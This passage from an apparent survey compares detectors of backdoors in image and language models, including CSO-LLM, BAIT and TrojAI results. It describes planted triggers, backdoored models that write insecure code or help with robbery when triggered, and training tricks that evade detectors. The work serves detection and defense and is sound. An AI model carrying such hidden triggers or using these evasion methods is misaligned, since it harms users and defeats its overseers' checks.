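They traced this to the first step of BTI-DBF, which doesn't limit the size of the mask M. If the mask selects every neuron, the model answers correctly with the selected neurons and wrongly with the empty remainder, so the objective is low even though the mask has separated nothing. In one model with a patch trigger, the mask selected about 98% of the layer. Adding a penalty on the mask's size, similar to the one in Neural Cleanse, raised the number of patch triggers detected from 5 to 18 and blended triggers from 0 to 20.

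They then compared this corrected version and the other detectors on CIFAR-10 models of three designs. The table shows how many models of each kind the detectors flagged, out of 60.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (wrongly flagged) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
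| Warped | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-dependent | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Quantized | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.6% | 72.5% | 78.6% | 86.4% | 97.2% |

Neural Cleanse has the lowest overall accuracy in the table, but it is hard to beat on patches and blended triggers, and it flagged no clean models. Its success with blended triggers shows that a trigger covering the whole image can still have a small equivalent. The model may respond to a small piece of the cartoon cat at full strength as readily as to the whole cat blended in at 15%.

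Xu and colleagues suspect that methods tuned to strong traces in feature space miss patches because patches leave weaker traces than the newer triggers do. UNICORN also wrongly flagged a third of the clean models here, compared with 1 of 20 in its own tests, which is just as serious for a defender. A search that can alter the image in more ways has more ways to find a working trigger in a clean model.

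BAN's own approach is to disturb the model instead of the picture. It multiplies every weight w and every bias b (a constant that a neuron adds to its input) by a number close to 1, and chooses these numbers to do as much damage as possible on clean pictures:

maximize ℓ( y, f(x; (1 + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ), with no δ or ξ larger than ε.

The noise causes errors that are spread over many labels in a clean model, but in a backdoored model it also activates the neurons that serve the backdoor, and many of the errors go to the target label. To strengthen the effect, BAN uses the corrected BTI-DBF mask to separate ordinary from suspect neurons and keeps only the suspect ones. It reports a backdoor if the predictions are concentrated on one label.

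Xu and colleagues also tried an attack whose trigger both differs from picture to picture and works only on certain source classes. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN missed all 20 backdoored models, while BAN and the corrected BTI-DBF detected all 20.

BAN's lead is somewhat uncertain because its 97.2% comes from its own developers. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF also did very well in the papers that introduced them, but each did considerably worse when a rival team ran it.

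### Scanners tuned to one kind of trigger

In *BEAGLE*, Cheng and colleagues tested scanners on triggers they weren't designed for. For each kind of trigger, they used 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, with most of the models coming from TrojAI. They ran two versions of ABS, one for patches and one for filters.

| Scanner | Patch, all source classes | Patch, one source class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warped |
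|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS for patches | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS for filters | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a scanner can be nearly useless on kinds of trigger it wasn't designed for. One scanner may not even handle two different filters. The filter version of ABS assumes that each new colour is a linear function of the old ones. That suits the Nashville filter, which changes the values in one colour channel, but not the Toaster filter.

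A defender can run several scanners and reject the model if any of them finds a trigger. Cheng and colleagues report that this is common but works only if the defender knows roughly what to expect. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, but the organizers told competitors before each round what types of trigger to look for, how large they might be and where they might appear. A buyer with an unknown model doesn't have that information. Each additional scanner also adds false alarms.

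BEAGLE starts from an attack that someone has already caught. Given about ten pictures that carry a trigger, it uses an image generator to separate each into a clean picture and the trigger. It then groups similar triggers and builds a scanner for each group. The scanner has to look for the type of trigger rather than the exact one, because the next attacker will probably use a different patch. When Cheng and colleagues just stamped the recovered triggers on pictures for other models, accuracy was between 55% and 83%. The scanners in the last row of the table did much better, but they can't help with a type of trigger that nobody has caught yet.

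### What is left of "shape"

In *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CEPA, a defense that assumes no particular type of trigger. They argue that a digital picture can be altered in countless ways, so no collection of specialized scanners could cover them all. Even an ordinary patch changes each picture differently, because the size of the change depends on the original colours.

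CEPA therefore gives every picture x its own change, δₓ, and asks only that all the changes have about the same effect inside the model. For a tested label t, it minimizes the average of

−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ·‖ g(x + δₓ) − g(x) − μ ‖².

Here pₜ is the probability of the tested label, and μ is a shift in the neurons' values that all the pictures share. The second term is large when a picture's own shift differs from μ. For any given set of changes, the best μ is the average shift, so the program alternates between adjusting the changes and recalculating the average.

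For a backdoor's target label, μ should be unusually large, and the individual shifts should lie unusually close to it. For an ordinary label, each picture needs its own adversarial change, and there is no reason for these changes to move the neurons in the same direction. Li and colleagues compare labels by applying the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse to the length of μ and to the spread of the shifts around it.

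| Index of the target label | Patch | Warped | Chessboard | Blended | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, length of μ | 27.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Layer 5, relative spread | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Layer 13, length of μ | 9.1 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Layer 13, relative spread | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The chessboard is a faint pattern that changes every pixel by 2 out of 255. It stands out in layer 5 but not in layer 13. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers and reporting a backdoor if any index reaches 2. But the clean model has an index of 2.02 in layer 13, so this rule would flag it too. The table includes one model of each kind, too few to estimate error rates. CEPA is also slow. It took about two hours on a CIFAR-10 model that takes 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours on a model with 100 classes.

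For the patch and the chessboard, Li and colleagues also measured how closely the pixel changes δₓ for different pictures pointed in the same direction. This didn't reliably single out the target label, even though the effects inside the model did, so a defender has to look for the regularity in those effects rather than in anything that looks like a trigger.

Size has a fairly direct counterpart in feature space. FeatureRE limits the share of neurons in its mask, and BTI-DBF worked on patches only after Xu and colleagues added a size penalty. Compactness doesn't carry over in the same way, since none of these methods considers whether the selected neurons are adjacent. They measure consistency instead, meaning whether many different pictures produce the same internal response or whether a disturbed model's errors go to the same label.

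The defender can no longer check the result by eye. A person can recognize a small, solid square, but not a trigger in a list of several hundred neuron values. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF can display their redrawn pictures, but their searches keep those pictures close to the originals. BAN produces no trigger to inspect.

A defender can still test whether the internal response leads to the target label on new pictures. Li and colleagues took pictures that CEPA hadn't used and changed each one until the model's neuron activations shifted by μ. The backdoored models then gave the target label to 81% to 93% of these pictures, depending on the attack. Li and colleagues report no such figure for the clean model, so it is hard to say how suspicious a success rate of 81% should be.

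## What takes the place of shape in language models

A text trigger, such as the phrase "Tell me seriously.", has no outline or area. A defender can count its words, but the count does little to distinguish backdoored from clean models, because three well-chosen words can change a clean model's answer as reliably as a planted phrase changes a backdoored model's. Trigger inversion for language models therefore needs a different search method and different evidence of a backdoor.

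### Why the picture-based search does not carry over

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the loss falls, but it can't move a token slightly from "seriously" toward "green". Trying every phrase isn't practical either. *CSO-LLM* puts the vocabulary at up to 150,000 tokens, which gives more than 3 quadrillion three-token phrases.

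Generative language models also have no fixed list of labels to test. If a language model works as a classifier, for instance by marking reviews as positive or negative, a defender can test each label in turn, as with pictures. But a generative model writes free text, so an attacker can make it produce any sentence, and the defender knows neither the trigger nor the output it forces. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the objective oscillates so severely in this setting that the search can't reliably recover either one.

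Two properties of a text trigger come closest to compactness. One is how concentrated it is. Many searches represent an unknown word by a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the result corresponds to actual words only if nearly all the probability ends up on a few tokens rather than spread over thousands. The other property is meaning, or whether the result is a phrase that someone might write rather than a string of unrelated words. Meaning is a weak guide because attackers can also plant gibberish, such as "mb", one of the triggers in the *CSO-LLM* experiments.

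### DBS: cooling a blend of tokens into a single one

*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces DBS, a method that avoids the table lookup by representing each unknown token of the trigger as a weighted average of the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. If one token has a weight of 1, the average is that token's embedding, but otherwise it is a mixture that no typed text could produce.

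Mixtures of token embeddings are the closest text equivalent of the scattered patterns from clean image models. A language model is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour on mixtures is largely undefined, and a search can easily find one that produces the tested label. When Shen and colleagues let the search use any mixture, the loss became extremely small for both a clean model and a backdoored one.

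DBS steers the search towards real tokens by changing a number called the temperature, λ. The search adjusts a score wⱼ for each token j, and the token's weight in the blend is

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ).

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "seriously", "table" and "green", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights then depend on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | "seriously" | "table" | "green" |
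|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

DBS starts with a high temperature, at which many blends of tokens near the planted trigger have a small loss. It checks the loss at regular intervals and halves the temperature whenever the loss is small enough. If the temperature were low from the start, the search would produce real tokens at once but get stuck on ones that don't work.

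Now suppose the planted trigger is "green". At a temperature of 2, the blend may already work because it contains some "green", so DBS starts cooling. By 0.25, the blend is almost entirely "seriously", and the loss jumps. DBS then multiplies the temperature by five, to 1.25, adds random noise to the scores and searches again. If "green" gets the highest score this time, cooling leads to the right token.

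The method can backtrack like this because wrong answers are detectable. A planted trigger forces its label on nearly every input, so a token with a large loss can't be the trigger. Most optimization problems have no such test for whether a better solution exists. Shen and colleagues found that DBS raised more false alarms without the cooling and missed more backdoors without the backtracking.

Cooling pushes every result towards single tokens, so a concentrated result is not evidence of a backdoor, just as a polygon is not evidence when the search can return only polygons. DBS instead checks whether the loss stays small once the blend has become real text. It reports a backdoor if the smallest loss over all labels is below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using models already labelled as clean or backdoored. On TrojAI test models, its accuracy was 95.4% for models that judge sentiment,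 91.6% for those that recognize names and 90.5% for those that answer questions.

### PICCOLO: testing how much a word matters to the model

PICCOLO, another detector from the TrojAI programme, works with whole words. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the method inserts an unknown word into clean sentences and represents it as a probability for each word in the vocabulary. It also replaces the model's tokenizer with matrix multiplications that give the same result for real words, so gradients can pass back to the probabilities. The search adjusts these probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences.

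PICCOLO doesn't try to recover the complete trigger, because the defender doesn't know how many words it has. If the trigger is "Tell me seriously", the search may put most of the probability on "seriously", which may rarely change the label on its own. A defender who looked only at the success rate would then dismiss a word that is part of the trigger.

PICCOLO tests how strongly a model discriminates a candidate trigger word. It examines how the model's internal representation of a sentence encodes whether the word is present, and whether the part of the model that chooses the label relies on this information. An unremarkable word should have little effect on a sentiment classifier's decisions, so PICCOLO reports a backdoor if one has a strong effect. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, it had an AUC of around 0.9.

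### Phrases that work on clean models

Some words ought to affect the label. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" whether or not the classifier is backdoored. The word is real evidence for the class, like the antlers that made an image model answer "deer". The paper argues that a trigger search should exclude such words.

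The experiments in *CSO-LLM* show how much ordinary positive words can interfere with the search for a trigger. *CSO-LLM* trained a small language model to classify film reviews, once on clean data and once with "Tell me seriously." as a planted trigger. The trigger worked on all the test reviews. Each of about 30,000 tokens was then appended to negative reviews, and the tokens were ranked by how far they moved the model towards "positive". In the clean model, "loves" came first and "masterpiece" third. In the backdoored model, "Effective" came first and "seriously" was only 830th.

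Three-token phrases were no better. The score below is the average probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", so it can't exceed 1.

| Phrase added to negative reviews | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "rolls deeply eficient" | Backdoored | 0.9990 |
| "infectious thoroughly incontournable" | Clean | 0.9967 |
| "Tell me seriously" | Backdoored | 0.9883 |

The best gibberish phrase for the clean model scores higher than the planted trigger, which ranks 1,892nd among the three-token phrases in the backdoored model. A defender who searched for the most effective phrase would find nonsense in both models and have no good reason to suspect either.

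Excluding every word that the model itself regards as positive doesn't solve the problem. The backdoored model gave "seriously" on its own at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a strict filter would remove part of the trigger. CSO-LLM instead gives each candidate phrase z a penalty if it works in the same way as real evidence for the class. It looks for a low value of

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z).

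M(z) is the score from the table with its sign reversed, so it is low when the phrase works. For the penalty C(z), take a review x from another class and a real review x′ from the tested class. Write φ for the values in one of the model's layers. C(z) is the average cosine similarity between

φ(x with z added) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x).

CSO-LLM compares two differences during its search. The first is the change the phrase causes inside the model, and the second points towards a real review of the tested class. If the two point the same way, the phrase probably works by making the review look positive. Ex-Ray makes a similar comparison for pictures, but only after another scanner has found a trigger. With the penalty, "Effective" fell from 1st place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd.

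The program keeps the 20 best tokens, tries extending them with more tokens, and continues as long as the result improves noticeably. The table gives results for a model with 4 billion parameters that sorts questions into seven topics. A backdoored model counts as detected only if the method also identified the right target label.

| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) | "mb" recovered (of 20) |
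|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 38 | 1 | 55 | 20 |
| Same search without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 3 | Not in its vocabulary |

A token counts as recovered wherever it appears in the result, so recovering the tokens does not always mean recovering the phrase. Still, 55 of 60 is close enough for a defender to try the possible orders. The poor figures for DBS and PICCOLO come from a rival team's experiments, and PICCOLO did much better on film reviews with two labels.

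CSO-LLM took about 23 hours on one processor to search a two-label model with 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version, which optimizes embeddings directly, took 20 minutes but doesn't return a phrase. Both versions work only on models that choose among a fixed set of one-token answers.

An attacker can also plant a trigger made of words that the penalty discourages. CSO-LLM missed all ten models backdoored with "fabulous magnificent". But other words of praise could also activate the backdoor. Twenty such words had a median success rate of 42% when the researchers tried them as triggers, compared with 13% in models backdoored with "Tell me seriously", so ordinary use would be more likely to expose the backdoor.

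### BAIT: searching for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, a detector for generative models, searches for the text that the trigger forces the model to output, not for the trigger itself. One target text in its tests is the propaganda line "Michael! He is the best!"

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. In a poisoned training example, the model has to answer a prompt containing the trigger with "Michael", then "!", then "He", and so on. By the time it gets to "He", the text contains both the trigger and "Michael!", and "Michael!" predicts the next token just as well. The model therefore learns to link the tokens of the sentence to one another as well as to the trigger. If a defender starts the answer to an ordinary prompt with "Michael", the backdoored model tends to complete the sentence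 without the trigger. BAIT proves that, under certain assumptions, the later tokens keep a high probability on average over enough prompts.

The program tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to a set of clean prompts. For each one, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over all the prompts, appends the token with the highest average, and repeats.

Suppose one of three prompts is about basketball. After "Michael", a clean model might give "Jordan" a probability of 90% for the basketball prompt and 3% for each of the other two, an average of 32%. A backdoored model might give "!" probabilities of 95%, 96% and 97%, an average of 96%. The defender looks for agreement across unrelated prompts, much as FeatureRE looks for neurons that respond the same way to different pictures.

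With few prompts, the averages are imprecise, and the right token may not rank first. BAIT therefore keeps several candidates at each step and drops those for which the model's predictions are too uncertain. It reports a backdoor if the score of a finished sequence exceeds 0.9. The threshold presumably has to be this high because clean models also complete set phrases predictably, and almost any model will follow "Once upon a" with "time", whatever the prompt.

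In tests on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five methods that searched for the trigger and its output together averaged 0.61. Three of the 125 were commercial OpenAI models that BAIT's developers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, so the method doesn't need access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that the published evaluation gives nearly the same averages for 153 models and six types of attack.

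BAIT needs a target text with several fixed tokens. If the backdoor only changes a one-word answer, there are no later tokens to predict. If it makes the model condescending or careless, the wording will differ each time. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT also missed backdoors that respond to the length of the input instead of a phrase.

### Detector scores and the intensity of backdoor training

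Test collections usually contain backdoors that researchers trained with ordinary settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied how intensively the model learned from the poisoned data, using three levels:

- For moderate training, they poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the trigger worked on 70% of inputs.
- For conservative training, they poisoned 0.5%, halved the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, and stopped at the same point.
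- For aggressive training, they poisoned 3%, used five times the moderate learning rate and went through the data 200 times.

In tests of three detectors (PICCOLO, DBS and a classifier trained on weight statistics) on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. Conservative training evaded PICCOLO better, while aggressive training evaded the other two better.

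The loss around one planted trigger suggests why. After moderate training, the loss at the trigger was about 0.6 and gradients led towards it. After conservative training, gradients still led there, but the loss was about 5.0, so a search could find the right phrase and still reject it for not working well enough. After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger but not to its neighbours, which left almost no gradients in a wide area around it. A search then has little to guide it to the trigger, as with image backdoors that respond only to the exact patch.

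Reese and colleagues found a similar weakness in TrojAI's detectors for generative models. The official test included only backdoors that worked on more than 95% of inputs, and four teams had a detector that reached a perfect AUC of 1.0. When the organizers ran these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the AUC only slightly, typically by less than 0.05. Still, a perfect score on backdoors that nearly always work doesn't guarantee similar results on those that work half the time, which might be good enough for an attacker who can use the trigger many times.

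### Reading a trigger from the weights

The searches described so far all run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows that this isn't always necessary if the defender has the base model, which is the model before it was fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task). The experiments use models that answer questions about capital cities. When the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests.

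To respond to "ledger", the model's early layers have to treat that token differently from before. Khilar takes the change ΔW in a layer's weights, relative to a trusted reference, and measures how strongly it acts on each token k:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖.

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. Khilar measures it by running the base model, which the defender trusts. A large σ(k) isn't suspicious by itself, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens most. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and spread s(k) among clean fine-tuned models:

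z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

This resembles the anomaly index, but it compares one token across several models instead of several labels within one model. The method returns the token with the highest z in any scanned layer. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found a token of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models of different designs. Khilar had fixed the procedure's main parts before making these triggers.

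When used to test whether a model has a backdoor at all, the method at first flagged two of six clean models because their trainer had used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which changes the sizes of the weight updates. Rescaling each model's updates to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that run.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the measured quantity to the training objective as a penalty, the method no longer returned the trigger in either of the two designs tested. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on other prompts didn't change. The models are also small by current standards, with at most about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector, which classifies models without identifying a trigger. Its AUC fell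 from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

For comparison, Khilar also cites a method that runs the suspect model and looks for tokens that draw an unusual share of the model's attention. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

### Triggers that are concepts

A backdoor can also respond to a topic or situation, regardless of the wording. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever it detects that a company has deployed it. No particular phrase is the trigger, so a search over tokens has no specific sequence to recover.

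In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such concepts for a defender who already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt related to fruit, then searched for a change to the model's internal values that would produce this reply to prompts about other things. To interpret the change, they compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into many features, each with a short description.

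The best version of this search returned features related to fruit. It also worked on a model that responded only to prompts about both fruit and snow sports. In a third test, one researcher planted a backdoor and told another only the fixed reply. The second researcher used the features as clues, wrote prompts on different topics, and found that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

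These backdoors were easier to find than real ones would be, because each had a fixed reply that hinted at the trigger. The hint wasn't essential, though. A simpler version of the search still found the fruit trigger when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer".

The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. The search started from the banana warning and found internal changes that produced it, but the researchers couldn't connect any of them to peanuts. The method also failed when they tried to work back from the names Phobos and Deimos to Mars in an unmodified model.

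In these cases, the search succeeded only in finding changes that produced the output. When a list of numbers produces a warning about bananas, a defender can learn no more about the warning's cause from those numbers than from a scattered pattern of pixels.

### Natural trojans in text

If clean language models often contain phrases or topics that set off harmful behaviour, scanners will find them and raise false alarms, as they did with clean image models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of these natural trojans, but they describe how one could arise. A model trained on text with harmful stereotypes, for example, may give toxic answers to certain wordings even though nobody planted a trigger.

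The experiments use planted backdoors, so they don't show how common natural trojans are. The programme's researchers looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the next. One backdoored model refused to help rob a bank, but agreed when the question ended with "CalatheaOrnata", a houseplant's botanical name written as one word. As it answered, the model gave this word a large share of its attention.

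A second experiment compared a clean model with two backdoored ones, whose triggers were the ordinary words "thick" and "seriously". Each trigger received more attention in the model backdoored with it than in the other two. This is better evidence than the bank example because it separates the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the word, but the experiment used only five prompts per trigger. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance. A defender would have to distinguish the trigger from everything else that receives attention, which in the bank example included punctuation and the labels that separate the speakers.

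So far, the strings of praise in *CSO-LLM* are more direct evidence of natural triggers in text. They work on a clean model, and an unaided search selects them over the planted phrase. But they come from classifiers with a fixed set of answers. It is not yet known how often a clean generative model has a phrase that reliably forces one particular harmful output.

### TrojAI's verdict on large models

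TrojAI's final report, from January 2026, calls today's largest language models an unsolved security challenge. It concludes that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers, such as abstract concepts, make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

This is too pessimistic for one kind of backdoor, as the programme's own results show. When a fixed phrase almost always makes the model produce a fixed sentence, BAIT can detect the backdoor in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters without searching the enormous space of possible triggers. The *CSO-LLM* experiments, published five months after the report, also show that a defender can recover a short trigger phrase from a classifier when the search accounts for words that naturally favour a label.

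Neither result covers the models that the verdict is about. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the programme didn't include models with more than about 7 billion parameters. The largest model in the *CSO-LLM* experiments has 4 billion, and search time would be a serious obstacle at a larger scale. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the search that took 23 hours on a model with 0.6 billion would take nearly four months of processor time on one with 70 billion. BAIT would probably work better on large models, but only for backdoors that force a fixed text.

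The verdict is most convincing for triggers that are concepts and for outputs without fixed wording. Qin and colleagues couldn't recover a concept from a realistic 8-billion-parameter model even when they knew what the backdoor did, which a defender inspecting an unfamiliar model usually doesn't know.

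## How much a result should change a defender's mind

A small synthesized trigger is evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that inversion finds small triggers more often in backdoored models than in clean ones. To measure both rates, someone has to build many models of each kind without telling the people who write the detectors which models are backdoored. TrojAI did this on a large scale.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

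In TrojAI, which published its final report in January 2026, research teams wrote the detectors and a separate test team built the models, 19,264 in all, roughly half of them with backdoors. For each round, the test team published some models with the answers so that the research teams could develop their detectors, and kept others secret for testing. Most rounds had two secret sets.

Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the test team ran on computers with no network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that this kept researchers from inspecting the secret models or helping the detector by hand. But teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might still have tuned a detector to the first secret set by trial and error. The test team used the second set to check for this. In round 4, detectors often did better on the published models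 than on the secret ones, but they did no better on the first secret set than on the second.

For each model, a detector returned the probability p that the model had a backdoor. The programme first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always returns 50% scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 99.9% chance of having a backdoor scores 6.9 on that model, so a few such mistakes can make its average much worse. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent much of their time adjusting the values they submitted. The programme later made AUC its main score, since AUC depends only on whether backdoored models rank above clean ones.

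### The same method in different hands

Three teams account for the trigger-inversion results: Purdue University, SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington. Their AUCs on image models were as follows.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, image classification | 0.91 | – | – |
| 2, image classification | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3, image classification | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
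| 4, image classification | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | – |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.86 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.93 | – | – |

The best result in each of the first four rounds was between 0.91 and 0.93. On object detectors, Purdue did at least as well with ODSCAN and a customized version of it.

Some of the differences could be luck. With only 144 models in Round 2's first secret set, an AUC near 0.9 is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. SRI's detector may have been as good as Purdue's in that round, but Indiana's was clearly worse. Its cross-entropy was 6.19, and it would have scored far better by giving every model a 50% chance of being backdoored.

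All three teams searched for triggers in the same models, so a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 must come from how they searched and how they judged the results. A defender can't assume that their own search is as reliable as Purdue's. One possible cause of the gap is that Indiana's detector relied more than Purdue's on the published models teams could learn from. On sentiment classifiers in the text rounds, Indiana scored 0.95 in March 2021, when there were 1,656 published models, and 0.79 in April, when there were 48. Purdue scored 0.94 both times. However, the two rounds also differed in other ways.

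A detector that does well on one set of models may do poorly on slightly different ones. The test team ran the detectors submitted in rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used artificial traffic signs, yet SRI's round 4 detectors did poorly on the models from rounds 2 and 3, while Purdue's did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3. A buyer's model will usually differ more from the models in any TrojAI round than these three rounds differ from one another.

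A defender also can't work out from an AUC alone how often a flag is wrong, because that depends on the threshold. As a rough guide, if the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 can catch about 83% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging about 17% of clean ones. Catching 90% while wrongly flagging 10% would take an AUC of about 0.965, close to the best result in the table.

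### Backdoors made hard to detect

TrojAI's organizers mostly used backdoors that worked reliably, without trying to hide them from a particular detector. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition whose organizers did try to hide the backdoors. They retrained a clean network to respond to the trigger, with a penalty for differing from clean networks. They also trained it to behave normally on incorrect triggers, which removes much of the basin that leads a gradient search to the trigger.

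The main detection task had 3,000 networks that classified digits, traffic signs or small photographs, and half of them were backdoored. The triggers were patches of random pixels or random patterns blended into the whole picture. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.74, and ABS, the scanner that starts from individual neurons, had 0.63. The winning team's AUC was 0.9998.

In another part of the competition, teams built backdoors to evade the organizers' detectors. The organizers then used one of the best of these methods to make 1,000 new digit networks for a final round. On these networks, Neural Cleanse fell to 0.60 and ABS to 0.49, no better than guessing, while two teams reached a perfect 1.00.

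Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can evade existing detectors and still be easy for a new one to detect. This is encouraging for research, but less so for a defender with one suspicious model. The winners of both detection rounds trained classifiers on the networks' weights instead of searching for triggers. They used labelled examples from the competition, and a defender rarely has examples made by the same attacker.

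Trigger inversion did much better at the narrower task of naming the target label of a network known to be backdoored. A team from Purdue and Rutgers combined K-Arm with the maskless search by Tao and colleagues and was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse and about 6% for guessing. But when the same team used these methods to locate the planted patch, the overlap was only 28.1%, compared with 28.4% for the winner and 6.6% for Neural Cleanse. On backdoors like these, a search can identify the right label even when the shape it returns is mostly wrong.

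### Classifying models by their weights

Because the weight classifiers work well, a defender may not need to search for a trigger. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) treat a model's weights as a long list of numbers. If all the models started from the same pretrained network, they first subtract its weights, leaving only the changes from later training. From a set of labelled models, they then pick the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean from backdoored models. Finally, they train a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these weights by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the model is backdoored.

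On three TrojAI rounds with image models, their AUCs compare with the best listed trigger-inversion results as follows.

| Round | Weights alone | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |

In round 13, the secret models had different triggers from the published ones, and the test team had made them differently. The weight classifier learned nothing from the published models that helped it classify the secret ones. Trigger inversion did much better, presumably because it tests what a model does and relies less on how closely the model resembles earlier ones.

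Weight analysis generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same design. It also works less well on networks trained from random starting weights. Two such networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so the thousandth weight in one need not correspond to the thousandth in the other. Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the weights in each block by size before comparing models. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on the digit networks from the 2022 competition, but it usually made the results worse on models that started from a common network, because it discards information about each weight's position.

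A backdoor can also hide among the many weights that a large model hardly needs for an easy task. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models and got much worse on large, complex ones, while trigger inversion held up better as models grew.

Trigger inversion and weight analysis also differ in what they need and what they return. Trigger inversion needs the suspect model and usually some clean pictures, though in practice labelled models help to set the threshold. It returns a pattern that anyone can test by stamping it on new pictures. Weight analysis needs no pictures, but it returns only a probability, and even its developers may not know what that probability is based on. Huster and colleagues expected backdoored models to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. In round 11, the average size of the weights didn't help. A classifier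 that used the size of the weights in each block separately was right 64% of the time, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

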